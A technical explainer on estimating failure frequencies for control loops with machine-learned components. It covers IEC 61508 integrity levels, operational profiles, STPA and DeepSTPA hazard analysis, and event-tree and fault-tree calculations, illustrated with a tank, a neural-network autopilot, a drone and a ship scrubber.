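# Estimating failure frequencies for control loops that contain machine-learned components

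## What a failure frequency means for a learned component

A control loop keeps a physical process in a desired state. Sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with a goal and selects an action, actuators such as valves, motors or brakes carry it out, and the cycle repeats. Such loops hold the liquid in a chemical tank at the right level, keep trains at safe speeds and steer airliners. Engineers have estimated for decades how often these loops fail, because deciding whether a plant is safe enough to run requires knowing both which accidents are possible and whether each is likely to happen once a year or once in a million years.

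The established estimates cover parts that wear out at known rates and software that people wrote to a specification. A learned component, usually a neural network, is neither of these. Developers fit its behaviour to data by machine learning, and it is not obvious what "one failure in 100,000 hours" means for it.

A learned component can have three roles in a control loop. It may estimate the state of the process, as a camera-based detector does when it locates pedestrians for a self-driving car. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes a typical car architecture with eight separate vision components. A learned component may also choose the action. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes a trained agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where engineers could not use a conventional controller.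 Bye reports that the agent worked perfectly once trained, but doesn't give the number of operating hours, so we can't estimate a failure frequency from this account. Finally, a learned component may advise a human operator, for example by filtering the many alarms that follow a disturbance in a power plant. Bye counts operators as part of the loop because they influence the plant in real time. Wrong advice does damage only if the operator acts on it, and Bye leaves open whether analysts can assess an advisory AI by itself or must treat the human and AI as one system.

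### Losses, hazards and wrong outputs

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system will not accept, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked plant. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, says a unit fails when it can no longer provide a required function or when it operates in any way other than as required.

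A camera watches the sight glass on a tank of flammable liquid, a network estimates the level from each image, and a controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The tank overflows at 4 metres. Suppose the true level is 2.0 metres and the network returns 2.1 for a single image. The controller closes the valve slightly, the network reads the next image correctly, and the level never leaves its band. The output was wrong, but the loop did not fail and no hazard arose. If the network instead returns 1.0 metre for several minutes, the controller keeps filling the tank, and the loop fails when the level passes 2.5 metres. The hazard arises only if the tank overflows, and a separate float switch may shut the inlet before that happens. A loss occurs if the spilled liquid then catches fire and injures someone.

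A network's errors can't be classified as safe or dangerous without knowing the process it is used in. *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (Iddir, 2015) gives the standard's distinction between dangerous failures, which can put a safety system into a dangerous state or stop it from doing its job, and safe failures, which cannot. If the network reads far too high, the controller shuts the inlet and production stops. That is harmless in a tank whose only hazard is overflow, but it would be dangerous in a tank that supplies cooling water.

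An error rate from a machine-learning test is not yet a failure probability. Bye contrasts the 94 per cent of correct answers that AI engineers may report with the failure rates around 10⁻⁶ that nuclear process control requires. These figures measure different things, so to compare them an analyst would have to know how many answers the system gives per hour, what share of the wrong ones would upset the loop, and how often another safeguard would catch the result.

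### Demands and frequencies

A demand is one occasion on which a component must act correctly. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on one demand drawn from its conditions of use, while the failure frequency is the expected number of failures per unit of time. A simple product connects them:

failure frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand use this product for safety functions that stay inactive until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) gives an example in which a fatal event would occur about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function that fails on one demand in 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years.

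Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces explanatory text from the IEC, restricts the use of this product to cases in which the safety function is adequately independent of the equipment that places demands on it. If one fault can both push the tank towards overflow and disable the float switch, the switch is more likely to fail when it is needed than at other times, and the product is too low.

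Many learned components work in loops that run continuously. Lundteigen and Rausand call this continuous mode, in which a dangerous failure may lead directly to a hazardous event and the useful measure is the number of system failures per hour. An analyst can still multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand, but that probability means little unless the analyst defines one demand and states how long it lasts. If a level estimator returns a value every second and each value counts as a demand, there are 3,600 demands an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would require a probability of failure on demand of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. If the demand is instead one filling of the tank, and the plant fills it twice an hour, the required probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The choice also changes the failure count, since ten consecutive wrong readings caused by one patch of condensation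 on the lens are ten failures if each reading is a demand, but at most one if they all fall within a single filling and the filling is the demand.

### Why a deterministic network can fail at random

A trained network with fixed weights always computes the same output for the same input, but its failures in use are still a matter of chance because they depend on which inputs happen to arrive. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) make the same point about ordinary programs in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. Engineers call software failures "systematic" because a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. The word describes this mechanism and not the sequence of failures a user experiences, which varies with the inputs.

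The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let F be the set of inputs on which the component fails, and let P(x) be the probability that a demand brings the input x. P is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations that the system meets in use. Then

probability of failure on demand = sum of P(x) over all x in F

F is fixed once training ends, and all the randomness comes from P. Littlewood and Strigini point out that "input" here has to include the program's internal state and the timing of events. They also describe a second uncertainty, which is that nobody knows F, because anyone who did could repair the faults. Testing reduces this second uncertainty, but the inputs would still be random even if the analyst knew F exactly. Some learned components are themselves random, notably language models that sample their answers, and the sum then has to average over those samples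 too.

A failure frequency therefore describes a component under a particular operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that when people speak of a program's reliability they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 100 in fog and one in 100,000 in clear weather. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of demands, the probability of failure on demand is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the same network, with the same weights, is used on a coast where fog accounts for 10 per cent of demands, the probability rises about ninefold, to 1.0 × 10⁻³.

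Random hardware failure is different because hardware degrades. A relay will eventually fail, and it can fail in circumstances in which it worked the day before. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ and technicians test the relay at intervals τ, the probability that it has failed rises from near zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, and averages about λτ/2. With a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the average is roughly 0.009, and testing every six months halves it. The network does not decay, so a yearly check that it still computes the same function will find no faults and will not reduce its probability of failure.

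This difference makes the standard terminology easy to misread. IEC 61508 defines "average probability of dangerous failure on demand" as mean unavailability, the share of time during which a device is unable to respond. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that software that responds promptly but wrongly is still available, so its unavailability can be zero even though it has some chance of failing on a demand. For a learned component, the analyst needs the probability of a wrong response. The argument from random inputs gives such probabilities a clear meaning for software, even if they are hard to measure, though some engineers consider them meaningless.

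### What learning changes

The argument so far also applies to hand-written software. Learning adds complications, and the first concerns the word "required" in the definition of failure. A conventional component has a written functional specification. According to the National Academies, a learned component has a set of training examples instead, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Nobody can formally define what it means for an image to contain a car, either. An analyst who wants to count failures must therefore take the criterion from the loop, for instance from how large the error in a level estimate can be before the controller fails to keep the level within its band.

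The safety of a learned component depends on smoothness between its training examples. Developers rely on an input between two training points producing a response between the two correct answers. The National Academies call such interpolation inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. Littlewood and Strigini warned in their 1993 paper that digital systems in general have discontinuous input-to-output mappings, so software validators cannot use continuity assumptions such as this one at all.

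The training data also affect where the failures lie. Learning methods tend to make more mistakes in uncommon situations, because a low average error favors accuracy in common cases over accuracy in rare ones. They can also pick up accidental cues. For example, one classifier of bears and dogs relied on snow in the background. Both tendencies make the component sensitive to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data after deployment. The National Academies trace such shifts to gaps in the training data, to training in simulation, and to changes in the mix of cases, as when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one with very different patients. In the symbols above, P has changed and puts more weight on F.

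The last complication is retraining. In an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, the National Academies want an "outer loop" in which operators detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the component. But retraining can alter the response to any input, including inputs that the old version handled well, so F is then a new set. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that repairing an ordinary program may introduce a new fault, and that confidence seems to return only after the program has run for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Frequent retraining keeps a component up to date, but it also shortens the operating record available for estimating each version's failure probability.

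### The target bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. The second edition, published in 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication of the third edition in early 2027, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes in that edition.

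| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year. The columns are consistent at that boundary. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that fails on one demand in ten and meets one demand a year fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, close to the upper edge of level 1. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour corresponds to one failure in about 11 years of continuous operation, and 10⁻⁹ to one in about 114,000 years. Under the standard, engineers may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control system, including a learned controller, unless they have built it to the standard's requirements.

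Littlewood and Strigini cite requirements at the extreme end of the scale: 10⁻⁴ per demand for some nuclear protection systems and 10⁻⁹ per hour for critical aircraft systems. Even at the second rate, by their account, an operator who flew 1,000 such aircraft for 30 years would still have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing such a failure. The IEC emphasises that a safety integrity level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A learned component inside the function can therefore account for only part of the allowed failure frequency.

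### Functional safety assessment with a learned component

Engineers use a functional safety assessment to show that a system meets such targets. The National Academies divide it into eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, development of mitigations, specification of safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification. The assessment is hardest to apply to machine learning where it needs a complete requirement or a proof. Training data replace the written specification, and formal proofs do not scale to large networks, so verification relies on testing. Maintenance also has to include retraining.

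The National Academies' main proposal is to work by scenario. Engineers divide the conditions of use into a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain, set an accuracy target for each, and measure the error rate in each on separate data. An analyst who knows how often each scenario occurs can then weight the error rates and add them up, as in the fog example. The National Academies do not take that step, and they identify an obstacle to it. A component also needs a detector for novel inputs, and any estimate of that detector's error rate rests on the assumption that the novel inputs used in testing represent those still to come, which nobody can check before deployment. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the underlying methods give too little weight to rare events. In a frequency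 calculation for a hazardous process, rare events may account for most of the total.

The calculation follows a fixed order. Analysts first name the losses and hazards and look for unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in a given context. They then arrange these actions into event sequences, which follow an initiating event through the successes and failures of the safeguards, and into fault trees, which break each failure down into basic events. They give each basic event a number. For hardware, it comes from failure data. For the learned component, it comes from development records, from tests and operating experience, or from the distance between new inputs and the training data. Analysts then work out how single errors build up as the loop repeats, and allow for backups that can fail from the same cause as the component they protect. Finally, they combine the numbers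 into a frequency for the whole system and compare it with the target. If no defensible number exists for the learned component, they have to use a bound instead or change the design so that the safety claim depends on other parts.

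## Finding unsafe control actions with systems-theoretic analysis

Estimating how often a control loop fails dangerously first requires a list of the ways it can. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook for practising engineers, produces such a list. Older methods start from parts that break, but in STPA the analyst takes each command and asks in which circumstances that command, or its absence, would put the system into a hazardous state. This suits learned components, because a network that issues a bad command has usually not broken in the ordinary sense and is still computing the function that training produced.

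### Accidents in which no component fails

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, works out how each can fail and how likely that is, and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, interact only in ways that engineers can examine pair by pair, and have no feedback between them. A control loop contains feedback by design, so it violates the last condition.

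Their handbook describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software treated them as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements and the engines shut down when commanded. An analysis that listed only component failures, such as a dead sensor, a crashed processor or a jammed engine valve, would have missed this cause.

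A frequency calculated from the failure rates of parts leaves out such accidents, so it is too low. Leveson and Thomas also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the expected rate, about 60,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for two weeks to produce two events on average. A part did fail in this case, but the design made the consequences worse because the same malfunction cut the power to the valves that should have directed smoke out of the cabin. Separate failure rates for the battery and the valves would not show this dependence.

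Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that fault trees and similar methods found, and many more. They cite workshop presentations as evidence. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) report that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used STPA in training to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas is also the lead author of that report, although it cites research from outside the group that developed STPA.

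### The four steps on a neural-network autopilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-controlled lead aircraft. The network learns by reinforcement learning, trial and error in simulation with a numerical reward for good behaviour. A runtime monitor, which Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance, checks each command and corrects it if necessary. A safety pilot is on board.

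The analyst first lists the losses and the hazards that would lead to them under worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and not naming components in it, because a component fault such as "brake failure" is a cause and would narrow the search too early. Hobbs and colleagues list five losses, from death or injury to a failed mission. Their six hazards include flying too close to another aircraft or to terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring hard enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements".

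**Drawing the control structure.** The control structure is a diagram of which controller commands which process and what information comes back. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects actions, and a process model, its internal picture of the process. In Have Leash the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the runtime monitor. The monitor enforces a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the test area. It sends on the safe command closest to the one the network asked for:

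u_safe = the command u that minimises ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, and each barrier constraint BCᵢ is at least zero only for commands that keep the aircraft from crossing one safety boundary. If the network's command satisfies every constraint, the filter passes it unchanged. A control selector then sends either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the airframe. A separate envelope monitor switches control to the safety pilot when quantities such as airspeed go outside their limits, or when the pilot requests it.

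Hobbs and colleagues found by working through the structure that their design needed more feedback signals. The diagram also shows that the network, the runtime monitor and the envelope monitor all receive the same report of the aircraft's state, so an error in that report can affect all three at once. Only the people on board can check the state independently, by looking out of the window.

**Finding the unsafe control actions.** Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, and they claim that these cover every possibility:

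- The controller does not provide an action that the situation requires.
- The controller provides an action that leads to a hazard.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A continuous action lasts too long or stops too soon.

The analyst writes down the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because, for example, a brake command from an aircraft's automatic braking system is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off. Three abridged entries from the Have Leash analysis show how Hobbs and colleagues derived requirements from unsafe actions.

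| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network issues a command that would cause loss of separation, loss of control or a breach of the geofence | Training did not consider safety constraints | Train the network with penalties for breaking constraints, or with the runtime monitor active, or both |
| The network issues its command too early or too late, and flight becomes unstable | The network falls out of step with the airframe and the monitor | Synchronise all three, for example to one clock |
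| The runtime monitor sends an unsafe command to the control selector | The aircraft is in a state outside the monitor's design range | Design the monitor for the whole range that the envelope monitor permits |

The entry for the network's unsafe command describes the command's result, not the context in which the network issues it, which Leveson and Thomas call a common mistake. This matters for a frequency calculation because an analyst given only "the network issues an unsafe command" can count nothing except the hazard itself. If the entry included a context, such as "while the lead aircraft turns towards a wingman less than 500 feet away", the analyst could ask how often such turns occur and in what share of them the network responds wrongly.

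The requirement on the network is also weaker than it would be for ordinary software. Leveson and Thomas turn an unsafe brake command into a rule that the braking system must not brake during a normal take-off, and a programmer can write that rule into the code. Penalizing a network for bad commands during training makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out, so much of the safety claim depends on the runtime monitor. Hobbs and colleagues accept that the monitor will sometimes miss an unsafe command and sometimes correct a safe one. They leave the acceptable rates of both errors to the design process and describe their tables of requirements as work in progress.

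**Deriving loss scenarios.** In the last step, the analyst explains why each unsafe control action might occur and why a correct action might not be carried out. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller fails physically, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. They insist on whole scenarios instead of lists of single factors. For example, an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels slide without spinning up. The braking system receives no sign of touchdown, so its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne and it does not brake.

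The Have Leash analysis includes unsafe scenarios in which every component works. The runtime monitor might send a speed in feet per second to a control selector that expects knots. A command of 400 feet per second would then become 400 knots, or about 675 feet per second. Or the crew might switch the monitor off and switch it on again after the aircraft has crossed a boundary, when the monitor may have no safe command to send.

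### Causes that a learned component adds

The general reasons still apply to a learned component, but "the control algorithm is inadequate" is too broad to be useful, so the analyst has to examine how the algorithm was developed. The tank from the previous section, in which a network reads the liquid level from camera images, is a simple example of the additional causes.

**Gaps in the training data.** If no training image showed foam in the sight glass, training did not determine what the network should return for foam. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly around trees. They traced its trouble in wind to too little exposure to such disturbances during training.

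Suppose the technician who labelled the training images read the glass from an angle and recorded every level 20 centimetres too low. The network would learn to make the same error. If the technician also labelled the test images this way, the test would show high accuracy, because the network's readings would match the incorrect test labels.

**A badly chosen reward** can lead an agent to act unsafely. An agent rewarded for throughput, with only a small penalty for high levels, may learn to run the tank nearly full. In a real case, the drone flew closer to obstacles than the 0.25-metre minimum in its operating requirements, even in calm air, so Senczyszyn and colleagues added a penalty to the reward.

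**Out-of-distribution inputs.** A gap in the training data is harmless until an input falls into it. The gap is fixed when training ends, but how often a missing condition such as foam occurs depends on the plant. An analyst needs that rate to estimate a failure frequency and cannot get it from the training set.

Distribution shift can also be gradual, as when deposits stain the glass over several months. A failure probability measured in the first month would then be out of date by the sixth.

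**A false picture of the process.** The tank's valve controller may be a conventional program that works perfectly. If it keeps filling the tank because the network's reading is far too low, the controller issues the unsafe control action, but the cause is in the estimator. The Mars Polar Lander case was similar. A failed sensor often stops sending data or jumps to an impossible value, and Hobbs and colleagues rely partly on such signs when they require the runtime monitor to check that its inputs are reasonable. But a network's wrong answer can be a plausible level that changes smoothly from one image to the next, and such a check would not catch it.

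These causes overlap. If foam that was missing from the training data appears during operation and leads to a false level reading, that single scenario involves a gap in the data, an out-of-distribution input and a false picture of the process. An analyst who gave each cause its own probability and added them up would count the same overflow three times.

### DeepSTPA

Several of these causes arise months before the system runs, a period that ordinary STPA barely covers. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) narrowed 144 search results to 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Most of the papers analysed only the system in operation, and the survey's table lists just two that also modelled the development process. All 31 treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, so none examined the learned model's internals.

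Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which keeps the steps of STPA but adds two parts to the control structure. The first covers the machine-learning lifecycle, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. It treats developers as controllers whose actions include choosing a reward or a network design. Analysts can then trace problems that surface in operation back to the stage that caused them. The second part splits the learned model into its layers and shows what each passes to the next. DeepSTPA also sorts the unsafe actions that a controller provides into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed".

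Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on a car's emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and selects the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA can already show that the component may fail to provide the correct braking signal. With DeepSTPA, they also identified two possible errors by the developers: a reward function that leaves out some of the goals, and wrong settings for the training run. Inside the network, they identified that convolutional layers, which extract features from the input, can lose information if their window or step size is too large. They also identified a gap between the network's highest estimated reward and the true maximum, which they attributed to causes such as poor generalisation and rewards that arrive too rarely during training. Their remedies included more varied training data,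 replaying past experience, and extra rewards to guide learning.

The case shows that DeepSTPA produces a longer list, but not that the extra entries matter. Qi and colleagues rated their own method as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, and they acknowledged that theirs takes more time and is harder to use. They did not report testing whether changing the step size or the reward made the car brake more reliably. Some entries also stretch the definition of an unsafe control action. A step size that is too large is not a command in a context, and Leveson and Thomas would probably classify it as a cause.

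A design error of this kind is also difficult to include in a frequency calculation, because it is either present in the finished network or absent, and so has no rate per hour. It only influences which inputs the network gets wrong. An analyst can still ask how likely the developers were to make the error, but that probability describes the development process, not the chance that the network fails on a given demand.

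### What STPA passes on to the calculation

At the end of an STPA the analyst has a list of unsafe control actions, each with its context, its causes and the hazards it can lead to, but no likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. For the tank, "the controller keeps the inlet open when the level is above 2.5 metres" stays on the list whether or not a float switch would stop the overflow. The analyst has to account for the switch's protection in the event sequences and fault trees.

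Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave likelihood out of the analysis. They argue that probabilities require random failures, and that software and people do not fail at random. They also report that project teams have dismissed hazards with plausible causes as extremely unlikely, and cite psychological research showing that people are bad at estimating the likelihood of rare events. In aviation, they object to requirements such as fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁷ losses of all wheel braking per flight. They think such targets made sense for brakes built almost entirely from hardware, but that nobody can ensure a system with a lot of software meets them.

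The argument about randomness is the weaker of the two, because the inputs arrive at random even when the program does not change, as Littlewood and Strigini explained. The warning about dismissed hazards is more persuasive, but it is an objection to guessing a number early and then crossing hazards off the list, not to measuring one later. Thomas and colleagues take a milder position in their report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's staff ask of every risk what can go wrong, what the consequences are and how likely it is, and Thomas and colleagues say that STPA findings, such as design flaws and undocumented assumptions, can "inform" the answer on likelihood.

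Work on learned components has seldom gone further. The survey by Qi and colleagues lists safety requirements as an output of all 31 papers, test cases for four and new system architectures for another four. It lists a failure probability for none, although one of the papers combined STPA with a method for assessing human reliability. RL-STPA comes closer. Senczyszyn and colleagues set out to quantify the likelihood of each loss scenario and tested their drone in simulation at five wind speeds:

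| Wind speed (metres per second) | Runs in which the drone got past the tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resembled those in training. The data support this claim only weakly. The calm-air result rests on 20 runs, and a drone that failed one run in ten on average would still complete all 20 about one time in eight. The success rate also understates the hazard, because the drone scored 100 per cent in calm air even though it flew closer than the minimum distance, which they had defined as a hazard.

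These percentages have to be weighted by how often each condition occurs, like the error rates in fog and clear weather in the previous section. If the drone met medium wind (9 metres per second) at one tree in ten, and calm air at the rest, where it never failed, it would fail at 4.5 per cent of trees. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not weight their results this way, and they caution that real flights may reveal loss scenarios that the simulation cannot reproduce.

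The total frequency includes only the unsafe control actions that the analysts found, so any action they overlook is treated as having a frequency of zero. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff noted that the quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the team, and that they did not yet have criteria for judging it.

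## Turning unsafe control actions into event sequences and fault trees

Many of the unsafe control actions from an STPA cause a loss only in combination, so an analyst cannot just add up their frequencies. When the tank's controller keeps the inlet open too long, the tank overflows only if the float switch also fails. The analyst must therefore identify which actions start an accident, which remove the protection against it, and which causes they share. Event sequences and fault trees record this information in a form that allows calculation.

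### From an unsafe control action to basic events

An unsafe control action can enter an event sequence as an initiating event or as a failed safeguard. It is an initiating event if it disturbs a process that was running normally, as when the controller leaves the inlet open with the level already above 2.5 metres. It is a failed safeguard if it can do harm only after something else has gone wrong. Suppose the float switch operates its own shut-off valve. STPA treats the switch as another controller, so "the switch does not close the shut-off valve when the tank is nearly full" is also an unsafe control action, but the tank has to be nearly full first. The analyst gives an initiating event a frequency and a failed safeguard a probability of failure on demand.

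The sequence starts at the initiating event and divides at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. The tank has one safeguard, so there are two sequences. Either the switch stops the flow and nothing spills, or it fails and the tank overflows.

The analyst then explains each failure with a fault tree whose branches come from the STPA loss scenarios. Alternative scenarios go under an OR gate, because any one of them is enough to cause the failure. Conditions that must hold together within one scenario go under an AND gate. The analyst stops dividing a branch at a basic event, for which there are data or at least an assumption that someone is willing to defend.

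For the tank, the inlet may stay open because foam covers the sight glass and the network then reads far too low, or because the inlet valve has jammed and ignores a correct command. Either way, an overflow also requires the switch to fail. This gives two minimal cut sets:

- foam on the glass, a low reading by the network, and a failed switch
- a jammed inlet valve and a failed switch

Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the scenarios. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared an STPA with an existing fault tree for the backup cooling of a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The plant's analysis listed 40 failure modes of 27 components, and STPA could identify all of them. The STPA also described operator errors in more detail. The existing tree had one basic event, with one probability, for operators failing to recognise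 that they need the system or failing to operate it. The STPA scenarios included an operator who connects the pump to an empty tank because of wrong instructions, and one who cannot reach the valves because of flooding or radiation.

More detail helps a calculation only if someone can supply a probability for each new event. Koivisto found that the number of scenarios depended heavily on how far the analyst merged similar causes, and concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took on the cooling system. But that system has no automated control, so the study is a weak test of what STPA adds for software.

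### The formulas and their conditions

Let I be the initiating event, f(I) its frequency, and B₁ to Bₙ the outcomes at the safeguards, in order. The frequency of the sequence is

f(sequence) = f(I) × P(B₁ | I) × P(B₂ | I, B₁) × … × P(Bₙ | I, B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability has to apply to the situation that the earlier events have created. An average over all operation may be quite different. The formula also assumes that the plant returns to normal before the next initiating event, so that each sequence starts with the safeguards in their usual condition. Sequences that branch from the same initiating event are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add their frequencies without double counting.

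For a minimal cut set C with basic events b₁ to bₖ, the probability is

P(C) = P(b₁) × P(b₂) × … × P(bₖ)

This holds only if the basic events are independent. If one makes another more likely, the product is too low, and the analyst has to use conditional probabilities as in the sequence formula.

The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs. The exact probability is the sum over the cut sets, minus the probability of each pair occurring together, plus that of each triple, and so on. Under the rare-event approximation, the analyst keeps only the first sum:

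P(top event) ≈ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(Cₘ)

The approximation never underestimates the total if the cut-set probabilities are right, and its error is small when those probabilities are small. For two independent cut sets with a probability of 0.01 each, it gives 0.02 instead of the exact 0.0199, but at 0.3 each it gives 0.6 instead of 0.51.

To get a frequency for the top event, the analyst uses a frequency for one event in each cut set, the initiating event, and probabilities for the rest:

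f(top event) ≈ sum over the cut sets of f(initiating event) × product of the other probabilities

If a result comes out in "per hour squared", the analyst has multiplied two frequencies, probably by treating a safeguard as an initiating event.

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The plant fills the tank twice an hour, foam covers the glass in one filling in 2,000, and the network reads far too low in one foamy filling in 100. The inlet valve jams open once in a million hours, and the switch fails on one demand in 100. The cut set with foam contributes 2 × 1/2,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁷ overflows per hour. The cut set with the jammed valve contributes 10⁻⁶ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁸ per hour. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one overflow in 1,000 years.

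### Why each unsafe control action needs two numbers

Foam and the low reading are separate basic events in this example, although STPA records them as a single unsafe control action. The split follows from the definition, since a control action is unsafe only in a given context:

f(unsafe control action) = f(context) × P(action | context)

The two numbers usually come from different sources. The frequency of foam depends on the liquid, the pump and the season, so plant records may supply it. The probability of a low reading in foam depends on the network, and engineers can measure it by testing the network on images of foam. Both numbers have to use the same definition of foam. If operators log foam only when it hides the whole glass, but the test images include any with a few bubbles, the product is not the frequency of low readings under either definition.

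An analyst who ignores the context can overestimate or underestimate the frequency of unsafe actions. Applying the one-in-100 figure to every filling gives 0.02 unsafe actions per hour instead of 10⁻⁵, which is 2,000 times too high. Underestimating is easier to do with a learned component. Suppose the test images show only clear glass, and the network misreads one clear filling in a million. The analyst would calculate 2 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe actions per hour, but the true figure, including foam, is about six times as high.

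A test set that contains foam in the right proportion would give the correct total for the network alone. The average would still not show that most of the errors occur in foam, which matters if foam also affects a safeguard.

### The exhaust-gas scrubber

*A Novel Method for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues, 2020) starts from STPA and estimates a system failure rate for a real design. The system is a scrubber, which sprays sea water into a ship's exhaust to remove sulphur oxides so that the ship can burn high-sulphur fuel. Its controller, an industrial computer, reads the fuel flow to the engines and adjusts the pumps and valves. A sensor in the exhaust raises an alarm if emissions exceed the legal limit, and the crew can then switch to low-sulphur fuel. The loss analysed is pollution in breach of the regulations, which can also bring the owner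 heavy fines. Bolbot and colleagues note that the scrubber is not safety-critical.

The STPA produced ten unsafe control actions with 26 causal factors. The controller might close the valves during normal operation, stop a pump, start the standby pump late or not at all, or fail to increase the water flow when engine power rises. The alarm might not sound, and the crew might not change the fuel.

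Bolbot and colleagues then drew an event tree that starts when the exhaust exceeds the limit. Two of its sequences end in pollution: the alarm sounds but the crew does not act, or the alarm never sounds. They turned the whole event tree into one fault tree, whereas analysts ordinarily keep the event tree and attach a fault tree to each branch. They used an AND gate to join the events within each sequence and an OR gate to join the sequences. They attached the unsafe control actions and their causes below, and broke the scrubber unit down into its physical parts.

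Bolbot and colleagues explain that, without the event tree, an analyst who put all ten unsafe control actions under one OR gate would count a wrongly closed valve as a breach even if the alarm sounded and the crew changed the fuel. Their published results imply that the scrubber fails to clean the exhaust about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in two years of operation. Counting each of these failures as a breach would overstate the frequency of breaches by a factor of 28. Earlier methods for nuclear plants, including HAZCADS, also fed STPA findings into fault trees, but Bolbot and colleagues object that these methods covered the order of events only implicitly.

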